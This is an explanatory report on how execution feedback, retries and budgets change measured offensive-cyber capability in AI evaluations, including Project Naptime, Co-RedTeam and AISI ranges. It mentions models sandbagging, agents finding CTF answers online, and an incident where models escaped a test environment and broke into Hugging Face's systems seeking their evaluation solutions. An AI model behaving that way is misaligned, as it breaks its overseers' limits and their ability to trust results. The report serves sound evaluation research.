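# How execution feedback changes measurements of AI systems' offensive cyber capability

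## What these tests measure and what execution feedback adds

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has an ability that would cause serious harm if someone misused it. In offensive cybersecurity, the evaluator gives the model tasks such as finding a flaw in a program and producing an input that exploits it, then scores the result. The score depends on both the model and what the evaluator lets it do during the test. Some tests accept a single written answer, while others let the model run its code, read the error message and try again. The same model can score far higher when it is allowed to run its code and retry.

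Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could exploit small flawed programs of about 100 lines. The researchers generated most of the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. The models did poorly, and most scored zero on the database attacks and on the buffer overflows (a class of memory error). The researchers concluded that models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

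Glazunov and Brand (2024), who look for software flaws at Google's Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks unrealistically hard. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with one string in a fixed data format, without any reasoning. It could not run the program to check whether the string worked. Their system, Project Naptime, let models run scripts and watch the target program in a debugger, and scores on the benchmark rose by up to 20 times. The models they used included two that Meta had tested. Within months, Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) cited the Naptime result and listed the lack of tools and agent designs as a limitation of its own new tests.

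None of this showed that the models of 2024 were dangerous. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought such tools needed substantial progress before they would matter to working security researchers, so the Meta team's forecast may well have been right for the models of that spring. But the team's test could not support the forecast. Glazunov and Brand worried that evaluators using a format like this one might overlook a real jump in ability.

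### Who runs the tests, and what depends on them

Developers test their own models before release and also bring in outside testers. One is Irregular, a lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Another is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that depends on developers for access to frontier models. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get new models from either company.

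Realistic testing also carries risks. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute gave agents internet access to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and how some agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and by October it could resume most of its testing.

In the United States, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026) called for a classified process to benchmark models' cyber capabilities. The process is to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines which models cross it and become "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but the order does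 not require this or authorise mandatory licensing. Officials completed the voluntary framework by the August deadline, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

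The stakes look higher than the word "voluntary" suggests. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported in December that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He did not report which test results, if any, led to those decisions. But wherever a threshold determines how much scrutiny a model gets, a test that understates the model's capability can wrongly place it below that threshold, and outsiders cannot check how a classified benchmark accounts for this.

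### From a single answer to an agent

In single-shot prompting, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer, without running anything or seeing a result. The evaluator may let the model reason at length first, but the model has no execution results to check its reasoning against.

An agent needs a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, keeps its history and runs it in a loop. *DCAS* (2026), a paper on coding agents, adds that the scaffold decides when the agent has finished. The scaffold first sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model returns an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold executes the command, usually on an isolated machine, adds the output to the history and sends the history back to the model for its next action. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a limit. A trajectory is one complete run of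 an agent on one task.

Execution feedback is the compiler errors, program output, crashes and test results that a model sees after its code or command has run. It gives the model new evidence without changing its weights. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) says that after a failed test, an agent may revise its code, inspect another component, return to an earlier state, ask for help or give up. A single-shot test allows none of these responses. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that extra compute seems to help most in fields where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, such as cybersecurity, code and mathematics.

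Cyber evaluations commonly use two kinds of task. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach an objective. AISI estimates that one of its ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators also use human working time to compare models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

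### Four differences that travel together

Moving from single-shot prompting to an agent usually changes four things: the model can use tools and see program output, it can retry, it may be told when it has succeeded, and it has a larger token budget. People often call all four together "feedback" or "agentic testing", but each has a different effect, and a harmless programming task is enough to show how.

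Suppose the task is to write a C program that reads numbers from a file and prints their average, and the model's first draft uses an undeclared variable. In a single-shot test, that draft is the final answer. The grader tries to compile it, fails, and records a zero, as it would for nonsense.

If the model has a compiler, the error message identifies the undeclared variable and the line it is on. The model adds the declaration, and the program compiles. The model then runs it on a test file containing 3 and 4. The program should print 3.5 but prints 3, because the division drops the fraction, and the model fixes that too. Tools and program output add feedback that points to particular faults, so the evaluator does not have to supply hints.

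The model submits its program, and the evaluator's hidden test includes an empty file. The program should report that there is nothing to average, but it divides zero by zero and prints the code for "not a number". If the rules allow only one submission, the run has failed. A retry gives the model another chance at a scored answer. Evaluators can let the model resubmit within the same trajectory, where it can build on earlier work. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models do this up to 999 times. Evaluators can also start several fresh trajectories and count the task as solved if any succeeds.

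The usual measure for fresh attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 5% chance per attempt becomes about 40% over ten attempts, but if p = 0, pass@k stays at zero however often the model tries. Bhatt and colleagues also queried each model several times, but they averaged the scores instead of counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Averaging gives a steadier estimate of p.

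A success signal is a message indicating whether the model's submitted answer was correct. McFadyen and colleagues call it oracle score feedback, and they ran their main experiment both with and without it. Without it, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved" and had to judge whether it had solved the task. In the averaging example, a model with no signal may well stop because its program compiles and passes every test it has seen, or it may keep going and break something that worked. The signal shows that a fault remains but not which one, so the model still has to identify the empty-file case unaided.

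All this work uses tokens, the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that models process. The token budget caps how many tokens a model may read and write in one trajectory. If the model reaches the cap just after the second correction, the run ends with a nearly finished program and a score of zero. A bigger budget adds no information about the task, but it lets the model make more use of the output, the retries and the signal. AISI therefore wants evaluators to report a capability curve, which plots success rate against the token budget, instead of a single score.

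These distinctions are slightly less clear in security tasks. When the goal is to crash a program, the crash that an agent sees in its debugger is both program output and proof of success. Similarly, an agent that recovers a string in the format of a flag has little need for confirmation. On some tasks, then, an evaluator who withholds the success signal may be keeping very little information from the agent.

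Published tests have set the four factors in very different ways:

| | CyberSecEval 2 | Project Naptime | McFadyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and program output | None | Code browser, Python, debugger | Shell and Python on tasks with a working environment; none on question-and-answer tasks |
| Retries | None; repeated queries averaged | Several separate trajectories | Resubmission within a trajectory; five trajectories per task |
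| Success signal | None | Automatic check when the agent reports success | With and without; always present on cyber tasks |
| Room to work | One string, no written reasoning | A capped number of steps | Millions of tokens per trajectory |

The increase from the first column to the second therefore can't be credited to execution feedback alone. Naptime gave models program output, but it also gave them space to reason in writing and a check on their answers, and its highest scores came from several attempts per task. McFadyen and colleagues isolate the success signal by holding the model, tools and budget fixed, but only on tasks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. In all their cyber runs the model had the signal, so those runs can't show how much the signal contributes to an attack.

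### What a low score leaves open

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to draw out a model's best performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of methods, including further training on the skill under test, better prompts, teams of agents and whatever tools raise the score most. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what the same model could achieve with a better set-up. No evaluator can measure the whole gap, because nobody knows what the best set-up would be. An evaluator can only measure how much better the model does with another set-up, which gives a minimum size for the gap.

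A model that solves a task legitimately has shown that it can do it, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability or the test may have stopped it. Some successes are not legitimate. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites agents that found the answers to CTFs in online blogs.

Sometimes a test's settings prevent the model from answering at all. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SecEval, a set of multiple-choice questions. SecEval's settings capped each answer at five tokens, but the service hosting the model rejected any cap below 16, so all 2,189 requests returned error messages. The scoring software treated those messages as answers, found stray letters from A to D in them, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a cap of 16 tokens, the model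 scored 81.4%. Reading a single record would have revealed the error, but the score alone looked like that of a model that knew nothing about security.

Other obstacles are harder to spot. A refusal counts as a failure, which is one reason some cyber tests lower a model's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) describes such configurations as a way to measure underlying capability rather than ordinary behaviour. Scaffolds can also be an obstacle. *SERA* (2026) points out that a model that cannot reliably produce tool calls in the required format cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. Glazunov and Brand left Mistral's models out of their results because they could not get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with that company's interface. Readers would have mistaken this interface problem for a lack of skill if the results had listed zeros instead.

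Evaluators can check whether a limit is holding a model back by loosening it and seeing whether the score rises. If the score doesn't rise, the result is inconclusive, because McFadyen and colleagues note that a timeout, a cap on turns or poor handling of the history can also flatten a score, and that longer runs sometimes make performance worse. The evaluator then has to look at where the runs failed. AISI did this with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that failed to complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range built around operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer checkpoint of the same model later completed both of AISI's ranges, but this does not prove that the earlier one could have.

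## Deciding whose capability the test should bound

AISI's caution over Cooling Tower comes from its choice of what claim the score should support. Every evaluator makes this choice, knowingly or not, before picking tools or a budget. One legitimate success shows that a model can take over a network, but showing that it cannot requires a good reason to think that a better-equipped attempt would also have failed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds.

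Developers want upper bounds because a decision to release a model often rests on the claim that its capability falls below some threshold. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a claim must contain. The developer names an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack and works out what score a more skilled attacker would reach. If the non-expert scores lower than that even with the model's help, the developer can argue that the model doesn't make novices as capable as more skilled attackers. The argument fails if the tasks are poor stand-ins or if the model could have done better with a different test setup. A stricter version, in *Safety Cases* (2024), requires the model to fail the tasks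 even after fine-tuning, which is further training on the skill being tested.

Chance alone can also produce a string of failures. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a claim of inability as a hypothesis to be tested statistically. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate p₀, runs n independent trials and checks whether the results rule out a true rate of p₀ or more. If every trial fails, the evaluator can rule it out at the usual 5% level only when (1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05. Ten failures out of ten are therefore consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in a row. When they applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited claims of "no capability" had too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

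This arithmetic accounts only for chance. All 299 failures could come from a set-up that no serious attacker would use, and two RAND studies show how much the set-up can matter. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a randomised trial in which 157 people attempted simulated attacks, half of them with AI models from 2025. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI access raised novices' completion rate by an estimated 18 percentage points. Most of the estimated benefits of AI were not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that AI gave no benefit. For such cases, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits that the researchers fixed beforehand.

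RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The models were newer and also had tools, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. One model also benefited from progress that a different model had made on the target. Even so, taking the trial as a bound on what novices could do by April 2026 would have been badly wrong.

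### Bounding a person or bounding the model

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on how far a human adversary could get by prompting the model, fine-tuning it or building a scaffold around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in its deployment inputs unlocks dangerous behaviour that it did not show in the test. In both cases, the evaluator uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as what it replaces.

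For human adversaries, the argument compares their labour and skill with the testers'. Redwood Research imagines a red team (people who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. The contractors probably outnumber the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model, and each is probably more skilled, so if the contractors fail, the terrorists should fail too. This inference holds only while conditions stay fixed. Once someone publishes a better scaffold or training method, the developer has to test again, and a new result helps only if the developer still controls the model.

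Bounding the model's own capability is harder, because the evaluator has to rule out that the model could have done better than it did. The model might be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose), or it might have learned an aversion to harmful tasks. One remedy is to prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, on the theory that training it to comply removes most such habits. Another is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. A model that would underperform on the test should also underperform during fine-tuning, which would correct the behavior.

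Both remedies have gaps. If evaluators train a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and test it on the other five, the training won't correct a model that sandbags on just one of the test tasks. Training on human demonstrations can also teach a model a strategy that doesn't suit it. Redwood Research points out that agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did, so a model that learned to imitate those experts might check its work too rarely. Evaluators can try out their methods on a model they have trained to hide a skill, but only if they already know how to bring out that skill.

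For a claim about misuse alone, Goemans and colleagues consider sandbagging a smaller concern than evaluators not trying hard enough to draw out the model's capability. How hard evaluators need to try depends on the attacker they have in mind.

### Matching the settings to the attacker

Few developers describe that attacker precisely enough to determine how a test should be designed. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a coding-AI company, specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute. Microsoft wrote of "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" actors without defining either, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no cyber attacker. Microsoft does tell evaluators to scale elicitation up to the attackers' resources. *Evaluating AI Providers'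 Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 75% for this and asked for more detail on what those resources are.

The missing detail determines, for instance, how many attempts a test should allow. Zhang asks whether pass@5 or pass@100 better reflects what an attacker can afford, which can be estimated roughly from published prices. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download and modify. With $300, an attacker could buy three runs with Opus 4.6, six with GLM-5.2 or about 250 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a model succeeds in one run out of ten, three runs give a 27% chance of at least one success and six give 47%. The evaluator should therefore test cheap models as well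 as the best one, since 250 attempts with a weak model may be more likely to produce a success than three with a strong one.

It is also modest to assume that criminals can spend a few hundred dollars. Zhang's example of a small criminal group is five people who want quick money and have between $50,000 and $1 million. At AISI's prices, $50,000 buys nearly 600 runs with Opus 4.6.

No published standard fixes minimum settings for each kind of attacker, but these prices and the RAND studies suggest some:

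| Whose capability | Tools | Budget | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with a public product | The agent product as sold, with its safeguards on | A $20 to $100 monthly subscription and eight hours | About eight |
| Criminal group with a few hundred dollars | Public scaffolds and security tools, with both closed and open-weight models | The whole sum on one target | Three to 250 long runs, depending on the model's price |
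| State with its own engineers | Custom scaffolds, fine-tuning, private data, no safeguards | Over $10 million | Hundreds, until better set-ups stop raising the score |
| Autonomous agent inside a company | The permissions, credentials and network access it will have in deployment | The longest run the company allows | Enough to bound the rate of harmful acts over all planned runs |

The novice has eight hours, the same time RAND's participants had for the harder challenges, which allows about eight attempts at up to an hour per run. A chat window was a fair stand-in for this person's tools in 2025, but it no longer is, because a novice who can install Claude Code would have everything Sperisen and colleagues needed.

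No evaluator can fully match a state. The budget in the table is the top tier in Zhang's taxonomy, and a state may also have a private database of software flaws to train the model on, which evaluators can't access, as Goemans and colleagues note. They suggest setting the capability threshold conservatively, so that a somewhat better score in the state's hands would still be tolerable. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, member developers' thresholds centre on helping novices and on fully automated attacks, and generally leave out the most skilled and best-funded groups. A developer whose thresholds leave out those groups has no basis for a claim about states.

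An AI agent inside a company can mount an attack without a human attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, looking for the solutions to their own cyber evaluation. A test that withholds network access or credentials can't bound what an agent would do with them.

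The number of runs matters most here, because a company may run an agent many thousands of times. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that a clean record proves little about rare events. Suppose an evaluator thinks the rate of harm is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 trials or 1 in 2,000. After 520 trials without harm, the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is (0.999/0.9995)^520, or about 0.77. The evaluator's belief in the higher rate should fall only from 50% to about 44%, and it would take about 6,000 clean trials to fall below 5%. At the higher rate, a company that ran the agent 10,000 times would expect ten harmful acts.

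### Testing with the safeguards off

Many cyber tests disable a model's safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with leading American models. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, they disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep on. On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

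That gap compares the models' underlying capabilities and does not rank what the public can get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so an ordinary user might well get more offensive help from it than from a stronger model that blocks the request.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that pass a verification programme. For an earlier version, Fable 5, Anthropic reported that classifiers detected cyber requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. A cyber test of Fable 5 was therefore largely a test of Opus 4.8, and the two scored about the same. Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development.

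The Mythos score is the relevant one for anyone who gets past the safeguards, steals the weights or abuses vetted access. It doesn't measure how hard any of those things is. Measuring that requires a separate test of the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to deployment.

A score measured with safeguards on puts very little bound on what an open-weight model can do. AISI notes that users can remove the safeguards, run copies where nobody monitors them and keep those copies permanently. The evaluator has to assume no safeguards, add fine-tuning, and leave a margin for scaffolds that don't exist yet. Redwood Research's remedy for closed models is to retest when methods improve, but that comes too late if the developer can't withdraw the model. AISI acknowledges that its own tests probably understate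 the maximum capability of open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up for them. Even without such tuning, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the range even though its average was well below the frontier.

### Whether worst-case testing exaggerates the risk

Real attackers may fall far short of these limits. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* examines cybercrime communities and finds that AI had made little difference to them, though it also reports early signs of success in manipulating mainstream chatbots. The tests also leave out much of what stops attacks. UK AISI and CAISI note that The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Sperisen and colleagues add that AI may also be helping defenders, which a test of offence alone cannot measure.

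All of this is a reason not to read a worst-case score as a forecast of damage, but it is a weaker reason not to run the test. An analyst can adjust a high score downward to account for defenders, cost and criminals' habits, and others can dispute each adjustment. But nobody can adjust a score upward to account for an ability that the test failed to draw out. Evidence about what attackers do now also goes out of date quickly, as the two RAND studies show.

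The objection does hold when someone attributes a score from a state-level set-up to novices, which is a reason to test more than one kind of attacker. The University of Edinburgh researchers expect the most pressing risks to come from poorly secured AI agents that organisations adopt themselves, and a test built only around criminals would miss those risks.

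## What a model gains when it can run its code

Every attacker in the table above, from the novice with a monthly subscription to the state with its own engineers, can run code and read the output. A test that withholds execution therefore doesn't represent any of them. How much it understates what they can do depends on the task and the model. Project Naptime, from June 2024, is still the best place to start, even though its models are long out of date, because Glazunov and Brand reported scores with and without tools at one, ten and twenty attempts. Readers can therefore separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying again.

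### Taking the twentyfold gain apart

The study used two groups of tests from CyberSecEval 2. In the buffer overflow tests, the model had to exploit a memory error to make a small program print a score it could never reach in normal use. In the advanced memory corruption tests, the model only had to crash the program. Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's single-shot prompt to check that they could reproduce the published results, then repeated it up to 20 times per task. They gave the same tasks to Naptime, which allowed up to 16 steps per trajectory.

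The buffer overflow scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Model | Single-shot, 1 attempt | Single-shot, 20 attempts | With tools, 1 attempt | With tools, 10 attempts | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

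The well-known "up to 20x" improvement compares Meta's published single-shot score for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.05, with the 1.00 that the model reached with tools and at least ten attempts, so it combines the effects of tools and retries. When the number of attempts is equal, the score with tools is about 35 times as high for one attempt (0.71 versus 0.02) and five times as high for twenty (1.00 versus 0.20).

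The ratio of 35 is imprecise because 0.02 is a rounded number, and the true ratio could be anywhere from 28 to 48. Rounding has less effect on the absolute gains, which are 0.69 for one attempt and 0.80 for twenty. These gains are probably more useful to an evaluator who wants to know how much a single-shot test misses, since a ratio can be enormous just because the starting score was close to zero.

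The model can try several inputs within one trajectory, so a trajectory is arguably more than one attempt. Even if every step counts as a guess, the model scored 0.71 in 16 guesses with tools, compared with 0.20 in 20 guesses without them.

The score of 0.20 also makes the single-shot runs look better than they were. The benchmark gives half credit for an input whose length falls within a narrow range, and every single-shot success was of this kind. GPT-4 Turbo therefore half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 with further guessing, the maximum possible from half credit alone. With tools, ten attempts were enough for full marks.

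The comparison still doesn't isolate execution feedback, because Glazunov and Brand published no run in which the model could reason at length without tools. The tools also helped in ways unrelated to observing the target program. In one sub-task, for example, the Python interpreter served as a calculator for converting integers to 32-bit binary. The 0.69 therefore reflects the combined effect of reasoning, calculation, observing the program and an automatic check on the answer.

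Tools did little for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with 20 guesses and no tools, but 0.12 with ten full trajectories using tools. A model could benefit from Naptime only if it requested source code, wrote valid Python, ran the target and reported the result within one trajectory, and these models couldn't do this reliably.

The instructions were part of the problem. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's told the model that it had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score at twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. An evaluator who saw only the first score might well have concluded that the model couldn't use a debugger.

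### When the grader misses a success

The memory corruption tests show a smaller gain, and much of it came from a change in grading. A program with a memory error often keeps running, so an input can trigger the error without causing a visible crash. Glazunov and Brand rebuilt the programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it detects such an error. GPT-4 Turbo's single-shot score at one attempt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model still gave one answer and ran no code. Adding the full Naptime loop raised the score only to 0.36. Comparing the original 0.16 with the final 0.36 would therefore overstate the agent's gain, because better crash detection accounts for 0.16 of the 0.20 difference.

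At twenty attempts the loop mattered much more. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.42 single-shot and 0.76 with tools. The single-shot score had barely risen from 0.40 at ten attempts, while the score with tools was still rising.

Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the generated programs contained an unintended easy solution, a check that crashed the program when it read an unexpected character. They removed the check and ran everything again. Each cell in this table gives the original score followed by the score after the fix, with AddressSanitizer on throughout.

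| Model | Single-shot, 1 attempt | With tools, 1 attempt | Single-shot, 20 attempts | With tools, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 / 0.26 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.53 / 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.38 / 0.32 | 0.56 / 0.39 |

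GPT-4 Turbo's top score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, so the easy solution had inflated it by more than a third. Tools still helped, with a score of 0.55 against 0.32 without them, but GPT-4 Turbo was no longer the best model. With only one attempt, two of the four models did slightly worse with tools than without.

The two groups of tests probably differ because guessing works better on one than on the other. A program crashes on many different inputs, and a model that has read the source code can often guess one. Making a program print a particular impossible score requires an exact input, and a near miss earns at most the half credit, so it helps a lot to see how the program responded to the last input.

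### Removing execution from a newer agent

The models discussed so far date from 2024. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Google and Michigan State University, provides a cleaner comparison on newer models. It describes a system in which several copies of one model take different roles, such as planning an attack and judging its result. The team removed one component at a time and measured how much performance dropped.

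They used three benchmarks. Cybench consists of CTFs. BountyBench has separate tasks for finding and for exploiting flaws in real software. CyberGym asks the model to reproduce known flaws by writing an input or program that triggers them. These are the success rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025:

| Set-up | Cybench | BountyBench, exploit | BountyBench, detect | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
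| Model alone, one answer, no tools | 13.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| Full system without execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |

Without execution, the elaborate system was barely better than the bare model on Cybench and no better on BountyBench. Removing any other component caused a much smaller loss. On Cybench, removing execution caused a loss of 41.6 points, while the next largest loss, from removing the tool for browsing code, was 11.6 points.

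The Cybench figure overstates the value of feedback, though, because an agent usually has to retrieve the flag from a running program to solve a CTF. Without execution, it may understand the flaw perfectly and still be unable to collect the flag. He and colleagues left two code-reading systems out of their Cybench results because neither could execute anything. CyberGym is a fairer test because a model can write its answer without running it, and execution raised the success rate there from 14.3% to 31.5%.

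Even this difference reflects more than the effect of program output, because removing execution also removes the chance to correct a failed attempt and the confirmation that an attempt worked. The full loop could repeat up to 20 times. On Cybench, the full system averaged 362 seconds per task and the bare model averaged 50, so comparisons between those two rows also include the effect of extra computation.

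He and colleagues also gave the tasks to OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent not designed for security work. On Cybench, OpenHands raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 10.3% to 16.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.6% to 31.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 18.5% to 45.2%. The gap between the weakest and strongest of these models was 8 points in single-shot testing and 29 points with the agent. A single-shot test would have made the progress from one model to the next look minor, which is the oversight that worried Glazunov and Brand in 2024.

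The pattern is less consistent on CyberGym. OpenHands added 8.6 points to Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.1 to Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer, better model gained no more than the older one. RepoAudit, an agent that audits code without executing it, reached 18.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, close to the 20.2% that OpenHands achieved with execution. This suggests that careful reading can replace much of the trial and error in finding an input that triggers a known flaw. The published comparison stops at models from 2025 and doesn't yet show that stronger models need execution less on such tasks. It would be reasonable to expect this, because they can work out more of a program's behaviour by reading it.

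*Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) reports tests of execution feedback with and without a language model. The tests without one used Jazzer, a fuzzer, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and uses the results to choose the next ones. Jazzer triggered 8 of 54 known flaws in 12 hours on three processor cores, and still only 8 in 24 hours on 50 cores. Although a fuzzer receives far more execution feedback than any agent does, it can't interpret most of it. When Jazzer was combined with language-model agents that could read the code and see how failed inputs had behaved, the system triggered between 26 and 41 of the flaws, depending on the model.

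### Compiler and test feedback in ordinary programming

Security benchmarks rarely vary execution feedback while holding everything else fixed. Studies of ordinary programming sometimes come closer to doing this, and they report gains of zero to nearly 60 percentage points.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for ABAP Code Generation* (Wallraven, Westenberger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. ABAP is the language companies use to customise SAP business software, and models have little public ABAP code to learn from. The researchers set 180 tasks, most of them adapted from a well-known Python benchmark, and ran each ten times. After a failure, the model received the error message from the SAP system and could try again, up to five times. GPT-5 solved 19% at first and 77% after five rounds of feedback. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 24% to about 74%.

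Most of the gain came early. GPT-5 had passed 50% by the second round, although Wallraven and colleagues report that round's figure as 52.8% in one place and 58.7% in another. The model was still improving slightly in the fifth round.

The study had no control group in which models tried six times without seeing any errors, so it can't show exactly how much of GPT-5's 58-point gain came from the error messages rather than the extra attempts. If GPT-5 had the same 19.3% chance on every task, six independent attempts would solve 1 − 0.807^6, or about 72%, of them. Tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure, so retries without error messages could have solved at most 72%. The error messages therefore account for at least 5 of the 58 points, and probably far more.

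A weaker model provides better evidence. Llama 3.3 70B produced no correct program in its first 1,800 attempts, so five more attempts per task without feedback would have solved almost nothing. With error messages, its success rate reached 21%, and nearly all of that gain must have come from the feedback.

*A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a harder task, repairing 268 software packages that built successfully on one type of processor but failed on another. Each model had three rounds in which it could read and edit the files, and it received the new build log after each failed build. On the 163 packages moving from x86 processors to ARM, GPT-5's success rate rose from 37% to 48% to 63% over the three rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 9.8%. In the logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually edited files only in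 the first round and then rechecked them without making changes. All models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

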